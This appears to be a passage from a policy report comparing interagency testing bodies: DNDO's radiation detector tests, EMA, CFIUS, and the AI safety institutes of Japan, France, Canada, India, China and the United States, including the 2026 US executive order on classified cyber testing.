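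DNDO rejected the charge of bias. It described the rehearsals as a way to make sure the machines and the data collection worked. It told GAO that the masking materials matched the average radiation from cargo at a New York terminal, and that it had not meant the tests to find the machines' limits. Aloise and Rhodes answered that many real shipments give off much more than the average, and that another DNDO document had described finding the machines' limits as one of the test plan's purposes.

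DNDO also pointed to 12 extra tests that used different combinations of materials, which it had kept secret from the manufacturers and its own testing officials. Aloise and Rhodes accepted only part of this defence. Technicians had used some of the same nuclear materials to calibrate the machines every day, and DNDO had not asked NIST how many runs it needed for a statistically meaningful result.

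An independent review team discounted GAO's finding of bias, according to American City & County's *Report Finds Inconclusive Answers To Radiation Detector Test*. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008) also criticised DNDO for not fully disclosing the limits of a further set of results. The department cancelled the new monitors in 2011, after more testing, and in 2017 it merged DNDO into a new office for countering weapons of mass destruction.

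DNDO was a single office with one director, and outsiders at the laboratories, CBP and GAO found the weaknesses in its testing, so the case isn't simply a failure of networks. A better network, in which the laboratories could see and challenge the test plan early, might have prevented some of those weaknesses. GAO proposed that the secretary give any further testing to a group with no part in buying the machines. An AI testing body inside a ministry that promotes the AI industry has a similar conflict of interest, though this one case can't show how often offices that promote a technology test it badly.

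### What separates the better cases from the worse

| Case | Who decides | Clock | Staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | Committee majority, then the Commission | 210 days plus pauses | National agencies, which EMA pays | One decision for the EU, somewhat slower than the FDA |
| CFIUS | Consensus, with the president as last resort | 45 + 45 days, with pauses and repeat filings | Each member's own | Most filed deals cleared early, but weak monitoring |
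| Joint Authorization Board | All three members | No comparable legal deadline | Each member's own | About a dozen services a year |
| DNDO | The secretary, mainly on DNDO's evidence | A fixed date for certification | One office with some borrowed staff | Disputed tests and a cancelled programme |

When members disagree, EMA's committee can vote and CFIUS can refer the case to the president. The Joint Authorization Board needed all three members to agree and was under much less pressure to reach a decision. CFIUS shows that consensus can work, provided officials know someone else will decide if they don't.

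A deadline helps a review only if the reviewers can still reach a negative conclusion. The European Medicines Agency must give an opinion within 210 days, but the opinion may be negative, and the count excludes time spent waiting for information from the company. The US Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO) was working towards a date when the secretary was expected to approve a purchase. Adding materials that made the tests harder would have put that date at risk, so DNDO kept the tests easy. An AI tester whose report is due on launch day faces some of the same pressure if everyone expects the launch to go ahead.

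EMA is also the only one of the four that pays its partners for each review, and it seems to have the least trouble getting them to do the work. CFIUS left staffing to each member, and its workload grew five times as fast as its staff. Payment is probably not the only reason for the difference, because national medicines agencies exist to assess medicines, while many officials who work on CFIUS cases have other main duties.

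Checks by people with no stake in the result matter most when the tester runs its own experiments. The European Medicines Agency has two teams write separate reports, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States gets its threat assessment from an office that has no vote. The US Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, by contrast, brought in the laboratories late and rejected their main suggestion.

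These four cases are well known and well documented, and three come from one country, so they are not a representative sample of shared reviews. The American cases may look worse than the European one because GAO's job is to look for faults, while much of the European evidence comes from EMA itself. Only EMA and the FDA allow a comparison between a network and a single agency doing the same work, and even they have different laws and budgets.

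Legal power may explain more of the success than structure does. A medicine needs a licence from regulators, and a foreign buyer who ignores CFIUS risks losing the company it bought. EMA and CFIUS would probably get the information they needed even if they were poorly organised. The cases also provide little evidence about hands-on testing by several agencies at once, because EMA, CFIUS and FedRAMP mostly review work that others have produced. DNDO was the only one whose main task was to run new experiments, and it has the worst record of the four.

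## What have cross-ministry AI institutes achieved?

The American radiation detector office did badly at running new experiments, which AI testers also have to do. Japan and France have given this job to interagency networks. Canada, India and China also spread the work over several organisations, though in different ways. Japan's network is the best documented of the five, partly because its own government has criticised it in writing. In April 2026, two years after J-AISI opened, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) judged that the institute could not yet build its own test tools or carry out evaluations itself, in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) ("Directions for strengthening AISI, draft").

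### Who runs J-AISI

Japan opened J-AISI on 14 February 2024. The secretariat is small, and several other bodies have a say in its work:

| Body | Led by | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Liaison conference | Cabinet Office | Reviews government policy on AI safety |
| Steering committee | J-AISI's director | Assesses J-AISI's projects |
| Secretariat, inside IPA | J-AISI's director | Does the daily work |
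| Five partner organisations | Their own heads | Provide research, advice and information |
| Economy ministry and Digital Agency | Their ministers | Supervise IPA |

Four of the five partners are research institutes: NICT (communications technology), RIKEN (general science), NII (informatics) and AIST (industrial technology). The fifth is IPA, which hosts J-AISI.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's annual report of March 2026 gives the number of ministries and agencies in its network as 12 but lists 13. Slides the institute published that July count the National Security Secretariat and the National Cybersecurity Office as one member because both belong to the Cabinet Secretariat. Ten of the 13 were on the original list, and the health, agriculture and land ministries had joined by March 2025.

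The liaison conference brings together senior officials from the ministries and the heads of the partner organisations. It met formally three times in J-AISI's first 13 months, for a total of 2 hours 35 minutes. The Cabinet Office's minutes show that the first meeting (2024) lasted 35 minutes and that the second (2024) and third (2025), both held online, lasted an hour each. Members also met informally between May and July 2025. Such a conference can discuss policy, but it could not clear a test plan within a 30-day window. It also has no voting rule. Under the founding rules that the Cabinet Office issued in 2024, members settle open questions of procedure by mutual agreement.

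The steering committee instead makes decisions about particular projects. J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, chairs the committee and is also group chief data officer at the large insurer Sompo Holdings. As an outsider, she may find it easier to stay neutral between ministries, but her second job leaves her less time to settle disagreements among 17 members. Sompo also has its own interest in how Japan treats AI.

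In March 2026 the secretariat had six teams: strategy and planning, frameworks, technology, security, standards, and utilisation, which studies how companies use AI. The July slides show only three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. The slides may just be less detailed. If J-AISI did reorganise, it added a team named for evaluation, which the March list did not include.

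The Cabinet Office leads on policy for J-AISI but does not supervise IPA. *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応* ("Response to the LDP subcommittee's proposals"), a Cabinet Office paper, describes a plan to transfer new funds for J-AISI to the economy ministry on 30 January 2026, which would then pass them to IPA. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) wants the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor and J-AISI to have stable funding. Joint supervision would shorten the money's route, but parliament would have to change the law.

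### Structure or money?

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) and the Cabinet Office explain the institute's slow progress differently. In its annual report, J-AISI blames much of it on the structure of its "virtual organization", with its differing information rules and layers of governance, though it also mentions hiring problems.

The Cabinet Office says a lack of people and money limited J-AISI to producing guides for companies. It adds that J-AISI had not examined AI systems from a national security perspective for deliberate malfunctions, attempts to steer people's opinions, or backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system).

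The Cabinet Office also found that J-AISI had not become the "control tower" for Japan's national research institutes, which know a lot about AI safety. It merely used what they had already made. For example, NII built a dataset to make Japanese language models' answers safer, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. J-AISI also put its name on a test tool that NEC and other contractors had built. This practice gets useful work to the public but gives its makers little credit.

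The Cabinet Office's comparison with other countries gives some help in separating the two explanations. It lists 31 staff at J-AISI, including people who also hold posts at IPA or RIKEN, and about 30 at the US center in 2024. The American body had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for testing models before release, so a staff of about 30 did not by itself rule out that kind of work. (J-AISI's annual report puts the American staff at about 60, probably because it uses a later figure.)

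Their funding differed more. The US center had $10 million for 2024, or about ¥1.5 billion, while the table lists ¥380 million for J-AISI from a supplementary budget. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, since the Japanese figure may leave out regular funding. The US center also belonged to a single agency and dealt with companies from its own country. Headcount therefore can't explain the whole gap, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the rest is due to money, structure or access.

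The supplementary budget for the 2025 fiscal year provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen J-AISI, about 23 times the earlier supplementary sum. If J-AISI starts to publish its own tests while its members and information rules stay the same, lack of money was probably the main obstacle. If it still doesn't publish any, J-AISI's own explanation will look stronger.

### Guides, a tool and an agreement

J-AISI has published a lot for an organisation of about 30 people:

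| Date | Output |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Revised guides to evaluation and red teaming |
| March 2025 | A survey of known attacks on AI systems |
| June and July 2025 | Reports on two joint tests with other countries' institutes |
| September 2025 | An open-source test tool with datasets |
| October 2025 | A memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | Guidebooks on data quality, AI incidents and the job of chief AI officer |

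Most of J-AISI's guidance is for companies that build or use AI systems. The evaluation guide lists ten aspects of a system to check. The red-teaming guide explains how companies can organise attacks on their own systems, and its 2025 revision added detailed procedures and a sample report. J-AISI based these additions on red teaming of a prototype AI system, so its staff or contractors have done some hands-on testing.

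The test tool is a software version of the two guides. *AISIの活動紹介* ("Introducing AISI's work"; Murakami [村上], 2026) describes how J-AISI reuses existing open-source programs for running automated tests, such as UK AISI's Inspect, and concentrates on the parts specific to its own guides. These parts include questions for a human to answer, such as whether the developer properly tracks where its data came from and has written a system card (a public description of a model and its tests).

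Reusing Inspect was a sensible way for a small institute to save time. However, the tool is meant mainly for checking whether a company's AI system behaves acceptably. It is very different from a simulated company network like Zero Energy, and a well-kept system card provides little evidence of whether a model could break into such a network.

About ten companies have joined a task force to improve the tool. Its purpose is to study how people could use the tool and which functions to add, according to AISI Japan's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026). Separately, J-AISI and its partners are building a Japanese safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Saito (齊藤, 2026), who works at the Cabinet Office, hoped in *ベンチマーク構築プロジェクトへの期待* ("Expectations for the benchmark project") that the project's results would go into the tool.

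These outputs suggest that a cross-ministry network can do pooled work quite well. More than 30 organisations take part in J-AISI's working groups on robotics, health care, data quality and conformity assessment. Each can write its own part of a guide without waiting long for the others, and the guide has no launch date to meet.

The agreement with Anthropic is the nearest J-AISI has come to a formal relationship with a frontier developer. Murakami signed it on 29 October 2025, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's summary gives three main areas of cooperation:

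- Sharing information and good practice on evaluating models.
- Developing tools and benchmarks to measure models' capabilities and risks.
- Exchanging views on trends and future technology.

The agreement doesn't give J-AISI pre-deployment access to models, which UK AISI and the US center have each secured from several companies. It may make it easier for J-AISI to ask for access later.

### Has J-AISI tested a frontier model?

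J-AISI does not appear to have published a frontier model test of its own. Its list of activities for fiscal 2025 (*AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*), which officials presented to ministries in April 2026, includes guides, the tool, joint tests and the Anthropic agreement, but no such test. J-AISI helped lead the joint tests, which examined real models, but several institutes shared the tasks and the results.

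According to three official documents from a two-month period, J-AISI could not yet evaluate AI itself. This is stronger evidence than a missing publication, because a government may keep a test secret. The Cabinet Office stated in April 2026 that J-AISI had not been able to carry out evaluations itself. The closing section of J-AISI's annual report describes in-house evaluation as future work, starting with building a test environment. In May, Murakami told people working on the benchmark that J-AISI was strengthening its organisation so that it could evaluate AI itself, as UK AISI does.

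The government originally asked J-AISI to study evaluation methods and standards and to cooperate with institutes abroad, and it did both, so it would be unfair to call its record simply a failure. Its stated purpose is to help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. That aim gives it good reasons to write guides for business, but could make it awkward to report that a popular model is dangerous.

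The April 2026 plan would change J-AISI's job considerably. In the 2026 fiscal year, J-AISI would build a test environment with partners such as IPA and NICT, and over the following years it would use it to test whether people could misuse new frontier models. It would begin with new products from companies that have signed agreements with it, and later extend the tests from language models to agents and robots. The roadmap also lists tests for whether models help people make chemical and biological weapons, as well as tests for deepfakes and copyright infringement.

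The LDP has a more ambitious goal. It wants developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate frontier models before announcing them. J-AISI would at first rely on other public bodies and private firms for much of the testing, and later do it itself. These plans would not require any developer to take part.

Besides frontier testing, the new money pays for methods to check Japanese-language output, guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, and research at AIST on robots that work alongside people. The item on frontier models funds a study of how to evaluate them before release, including steps towards a dedicated testbed. The whole ¥8.8 billion is therefore not comparable with a British testing budget.

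### From 30 staff towards 200

In December 2025 the government set out to expand J-AISI. *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (Asia News Network, 2025) reported that a draft of the national AI plan called for doubling J-AISI's staff "immediately". On 19 December Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had attended the first liaison conference as science minister, told ministers to aim for 200 people, about the size of UK AISI. The cabinet approved the plan on 23 December.

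J-AISI had about 30 staff at the end of March 2026, and in May Murakami still described the growth to 60 as a plan. J-AISI's July slides give no staff number. Under the roadmap, J-AISI is to have 60 staff in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028. If it kept adding 20 people a year after that, it would reach the prime minister's figure of 200 in fiscal 2033.

Some of the growth depends on secondees. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office began asking ministries for people, and by April it was planning for 13, on loans of one to two years:

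| Work | Secondees |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification | 5 |
| Running J-AISI (planning, contracts, personnel) | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Liaison with institutes abroad | 1 |
| Surveys of how people use AI | 1 |

Only three of the 13 would work on security, and the planners expected most of them to be mid-level officials rather than weapons scientists or cyber analysts. They could free J-AISI's engineers from paperwork and help it deal with their home ministries, but few of them would be able to grade a model's advice on making a pathogen. The government intended to hire AI researchers and engineers directly. The economy ministry and IPA were also working on rules to let J-AISI pay higher and more flexible salaries, which should help more than extra secondees.

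The consultation on this plan involved many people with views on J-AISI. Between 3 and 30 March 2026, the Cabinet Office held two working-group meetings, interviewed four research institutes and met the ministries twice. About 40 officials, including some from the Imperial Household Agency and the casino regulator, attended the meeting on 7 April that discussed the result, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes (2026). The process took five weeks from the start of the consultation to that meeting, which is quick for a government plan but longer than the entire American testing window.

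Participants also asked for a regular forum where the partner organisations could talk frankly, and the Cabinet Office agreed to set one up. It planned to map what each partner was already doing, find the gaps, and revise the partnership agreements if necessary. These steps are sensible, but a network that had coordinated well for two years would probably have taken them already. The plan also calls for using Japan's security clearance system to handle information. Clearances would help staff from different agencies share secrets, but they wouldn't by themselves remove the differences between the agencies' information rules.

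### After Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, the day of the Cabinet Office meeting, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected companies for defence. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that Japan's government and some of its banks also had access by early June.

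This shows that Japan could get a restricted model about two months after its announcement, but the purpose was to protect Japanese systems, so it doesn't show that J-AISI could test one. Defenders look for flaws in their own software and fix them, while evaluators try to find out how much damage someone else could do with the model. The two jobs need some of the same skills, so J-AISI would benefit from an arrangement for sharing what defenders learn.

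Mythos also affected policy. In June the government published a draft revision of its AI plan, six months after approving the original. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the draft called for more cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. In October, J-AISI held its first joint technical workshop with South Korea's institute. Thirty people took part over two days, and the Koreans presented their red teaming of models that handle images as well as text, according to 春夏冬 (2026), an editor at the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Workshops are an inexpensive way to share methods, but they don't produce findings about new models.

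The most promising technical news came from NICT, one of J-AISI's partners. On 14 October 2026, NICT and two companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet, announced a platform that would continuously test generative AI with automatically produced awkward questions (日本時事新聞, 2026). They hope to have it running in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027. New questions would help because developers can train their models to pass fixed tests. If J-AISI could use the platform on an unreleased model, it would gain a good automated test without building one. But NICT has its own head and the two companies have their own interests, so somebody would have to decide who may see the results and whose models to test first.

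### France: two leaders and four members

France announced INESIA early in 2025, a year after Japan founded J-AISI, and kept it much smaller. Its members are LNE, a measurement laboratory; ANSSI, which protects the state's computer systems; Inria, which does public research in computing; and PEReN, a team of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms. SGDSN, which works for the prime minister, and DGE, which belongs to the economy ministry, lead INESIA.

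Existing lines of command simplify France's arrangement of two leaders and four members. ANSSI already belongs to SGDSN, and PEReN is attached to DGE, so each leader can give instructions to one of the members. Inria and LNE have their own management, so their cooperation depends more on agreement and funding. France probably needs fewer clearances than Japan, where the research institutes answer to several different ministries.

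The harder problem is disagreement between the two leaders, one concerned with security and the other with business. Neither can overrule the other, so a dispute over a report would have to go to the prime minister's office or stay unresolved. This hardly matters for routine tests, but it matters a great deal for the rare finding that a government most needs to act on.

INESIA has no legal personality, so it can't sign contracts, employ testers or own computers. One of its members or a ministry has to do so on its behalf. UK AISI is not a separate legal person either, but its ministry signs for it and one director answers for the work. A company that lends an unreleased model to France needs to know which body is responsible if the model leaks. A clear agreement among the six bodies could settle this without a new law.

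INESIA's budget is also hard to assess because it is not a separate legal body. Its members employ the staff and buy the computing power, so spending on frontier evaluation is mixed with spending on their other work. A small official budget would not prove that France spends little on testing, and the combined budgets of Inria, ANSSI and LNE would greatly exaggerate the amount.

The government launched INESIA with three fields of work: systemic risks to national security, support for regulation, and the performance and reliability of AI models. Its programme for 2026 and 2027 broadly keeps to these fields, which suit its members quite well. LNE had been testing AI systems for years before INESIA existed, and ANSSI can study how attackers might use a model. But the division of work doesn't specify who would combine their findings into a single judgement on one frontier model within a few weeks.

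France has taken part in the international network's joint tests, including work on how models behave in different languages. INESIA is not known for the kind of detailed public reports on new frontier models that UK AISI publishes. However, ANSSI and SGDSN handle classified matters, so some French tests could well be secret. The evidence that work is missing is therefore weaker for France than for Japan, where officials have described the gap themselves.

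In November 2025 France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, reviewed the second phase of the national AI strategy and called for stronger coordination between ministries. The review covered the whole strategy, including research, training and support for companies. It supports a general concern about divided responsibility in French AI policy, but it does not measure how fast or how well INESIA tests models.

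### Canada, India and China

The other three arrangements leave more of the technical work to researchers outside the central body:

| Country | Who does the technical work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | National Research Council and academic teams | The innovation ministry, with the research organisation CIFAR running the academic programme |
| India | Universities and other partner institutions | The IT ministry, through its IndiaAI Mission |
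| China | Individual members of the association | Each member for its own tests |

Canada opened its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council runs projects the government requests, and CIFAR funds independent researchers. In July 2025, Canada's institute and UK AISI announced the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI under human control. Japan's Cabinet Office values the fund at about ¥3 billion. Canada has also joined the international joint tests. Its main public contribution so far is research and funding, rather than regular reports on new models.

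This design suits a country that has many good AI researchers and few frontier developers. Academics are fairly independent of ministers, and a grant lets them follow a difficult question for years. But a professor with a two-year grant has no duty to set other work aside when a company offers access to a new model for 30 days. Canada would need a small permanent team to test models on that schedule, whoever funds the longer research.

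India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub with spokes. The hub, under the IT ministry, chooses subjects and invites proposals. The spokes are universities and other institutions, which carry out the projects. These cover topics such as deepfake detection, bias and making a model forget information. Most of the projects don't depend on each other, so a slow university delays only its own.

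The drawback is that nobody is required to combine the separate pieces of work. A better deepfake detector is useful to the public, but it doesn't help a minister who wants to know whether next month's model can attack a power station. India also hosted the February 2026 AI summit but is outside the ten-member international network, so it has less regular contact with the institutes that test frontier models.

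China introduced its AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 as its counterpart to safety institutes abroad. It links leading institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. The association has served largely as a way for Chinese experts to talk with foreign ones, and its members run tests under their own names.

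One of them, Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published the kind of test that J-AISI is still preparing for. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, released in July 2025, its researchers tested Chinese and American models for risks including cyber attacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. They used a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk, and found that none of the models had crossed a red line.

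The report is evidence of technical ability inside the Chinese network, but the association deserves little of the credit, since a well-staffed laboratory could have done the same work without it. The laboratory that did the work also develops its own AI models, so it is not an independent judge of the field. A published test also doesn't show that the testers had access before release, or that Chinese officials would have delayed a launch if a model had crossed the red line.

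## What happened when the United States split testing among agencies?

J-AISI still could not test frontier models itself two years after it opened. The American network, by contrast, began with a center that already had agreements to see new models early, which it had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That November, the center brought in agencies that knew about weapons and hacking. But in June 2026, President Trump gave other agencies the lead in testing models' hacking ability. By November 2026, the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

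### What TRAINS brought together

The Commerce Department announced TRAINS on 20 November 2024, carrying out a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. TRAINS covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyber attacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. According to NIST, each member would contribute expertise, facilities and other resources. Together they would develop new tests, assess national security risks and conduct red teaming.

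The center chairs the taskforce but is a weak lead agency, because an office inside a standards agency can't order the NSA or a weapons laboratory to supply staff.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten national laboratories that joined at the start, named two representatives, a research psychologist who led a subcommittee on AI literacy and the head of the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Both had other jobs. Two people in that position can find the right colleague to grade an answer about a pathogen, but they can't do much of the testing themselves.

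NIST's announcement listed six departments and agencies, and by May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten. Most of the taskforce's work is not public, so the growth in membership doesn't show whether its tests improved.

### Five developers and more than 40 evaluations

The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the center access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

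The agreements' terms suit a network well. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which British testers had asked for in 2024. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

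Having one office negotiate for every agency saves a lot of work. If ten agencies each had to reach an agreement with five developers, they would need 50 agreements. With the center as a hub, the government needs five agreements with developers and ten internal arrangements. In theory, each developer also has to trust fewer organisations with an unreleased model, though every agency that joins a test still needs access to the model.

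By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of leading models that were still unreleased. The figure is hard to interpret because NIST did not separate pre-release tests from later ones, and an afternoon of automated questions may count the same as a month of red teaming. Still, it is a much longer testing record than Japan's or France's network has made public.

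### How the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and published the results on 1 May. CAISI (2026) describes nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The testers had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so they could not drop one whose score they disliked.

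The evaluators ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check their setup, they repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests and got the same result. Two of the nine benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek was much less likely to have trained its model on them. The center built one of these, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language.

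| Benchmark | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The combined score uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). The testers fitted these numbers to all the results, giving the five fields equal weight, and converted them to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points therefore multiplies the odds by about 14, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the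 time.

The center concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models about two months old. However, V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where the center compared costs.

This is competent work, and it shows why a government might want tests of its own. The Chinese model nearly matched the American ones on the science and mathematics questions in the table, and a large gap appeared only on the harder or less familiar tasks. But the eight-month figure is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on which tests the center chose and how it weighted them. The testers also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

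The DeepSeek test is poor evidence about the network. The center needed nobody's permission to download the model, and it used mostly automated tests. In its account, the center names no other agency among the testers. The work did not require a weapons laboratory to grade answers or a security agency to clear plans, and those are the steps likely to slow a network down.

### What the June 2026 order says

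On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its section on frontier models, published in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for early access. It divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
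| Develop and maintain the classified tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
| Determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, others from the defence department |
| Design the access scheme with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser and NIST |

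The order gives NIST, the center's parent agency, only a consulting role on the tests and the access scheme, and doesn't list it among those the NSA's director must consult on the threshold. The order doesn't mention the center or TRAINS, although it allows coordination with other agencies.

The order gives the classified tests and the access scheme to Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly, but summaries sometimes divide the work differently. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA as the lead agency for the tests and Treasury as the lead for the access scheme.

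The order is ambiguous about what the NSA's director decides. It directs the three agencies to determine the threshold at which a model counts as covered, then adds, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. It could also mean that the director decides whether a particular model has reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the director to have both powers. Elsewhere, the order allows developers to ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, without naming an agency.

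Once a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may not get the model until some time after those partners do, so a finding on day 40 could still be early enough to change the public launch. An earlier draft reportedly called for a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

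The order has strengths as a way of dividing up decisions. It gives several officials a right to be consulted but no veto, and it gives one person the final say on the threshold. This avoids requiring 17 agencies to agree. The order also sets a deadline for the framework.

But the order covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers might never count as a covered frontier model. Biological and chemical risks stayed with the center. According to its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, including cybersecurity, and is the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

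Two government teams could therefore test the same model for hacking ability, one under the developer's agreement with the center and one under the order. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. Duplicate tests can catch errors only if somebody compares the results, and the order doesn't assign anyone to do that.

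### A framework that outsiders can't read

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that a White House official had said the framework was complete by its deadline and talks on next steps were under way. Two months is quick for three agencies that had to consult several others.

But the White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders can't check what the tests involve, who carries them out or what happens when a model reaches the threshold. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but it is less clear why the division of responsibilities must be secret too.

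Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). This suggests that the agency didn't yet have access to all of them. In July, the Congressional Research Service had already warned that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

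The administration has meanwhile used power the framework does not give it. In June a White House directive led Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models, Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that this was the first known case of the government essentially telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public and had to be shut off.

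In December, VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He added that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. If VandeHei is right, participation is less voluntary in practice than in law.

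VandeHei did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted, so his account can't show how often testing changed a launch. Companies may also have cooperated for reasons other than the test results. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August, technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts, and members of Congress were criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

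### A center without a director

The center had three leaders in about half a year. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of being hired, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) describes this as a change of plan about a researcher who had worked at Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, was in the job by 5 May and resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, an agency with a budget of $1.85 billion, has also been the center's acting director.

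These changes affect TRAINS too, because the center chairs it. Members are more likely to lend a good physicist to someone they know and expect to deal with next year. Each departure means rebuilding trust, as in the partnerships Huxham and Vangen studied.

The center's funding did not grow with its workload. In April 2026, some members of the House of Representatives asked for more funding in a letter that the advocacy group ARI put online. ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts the center's latest allocation at $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement. The center also received $10 million in 2024, when it had agreements with two developers instead of five.

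If the center has about 60 staff, as J-AISI's annual report says, $10 million comes to roughly $167,000 a person. That has to cover salary, benefits and computing, although other parts of NIST or the center's partners may pay for some of this. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at a House hearing that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources".

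The Associated Press put the center's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That is a fair comparison of the two offices but not of the two countries, because it leaves out whatever the NSA and the national laboratories spend on testing models, which nobody outside the US government knows.

### Why the reports stopped

In early June 2026, officials told the center to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. Gizmodo, again citing the *Wall Street Journal*, named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Cairncross also gained from the new order, under which he is consulted on both the tests and the threshold.

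Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the halt. In his *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026), released on 30 June, he argued that the ability to evaluate frontier models would only become more important. He also praised the center for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. Publishing the results had supporters in the president's own party, partly because they made American companies look good.

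The halt was partial. The center later assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and listed the assessment among its public updates. On 23 July, it and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of another Chinese model. The assessment appeared seven days after the model's release and four days before its developer planned to make the weights available for download.

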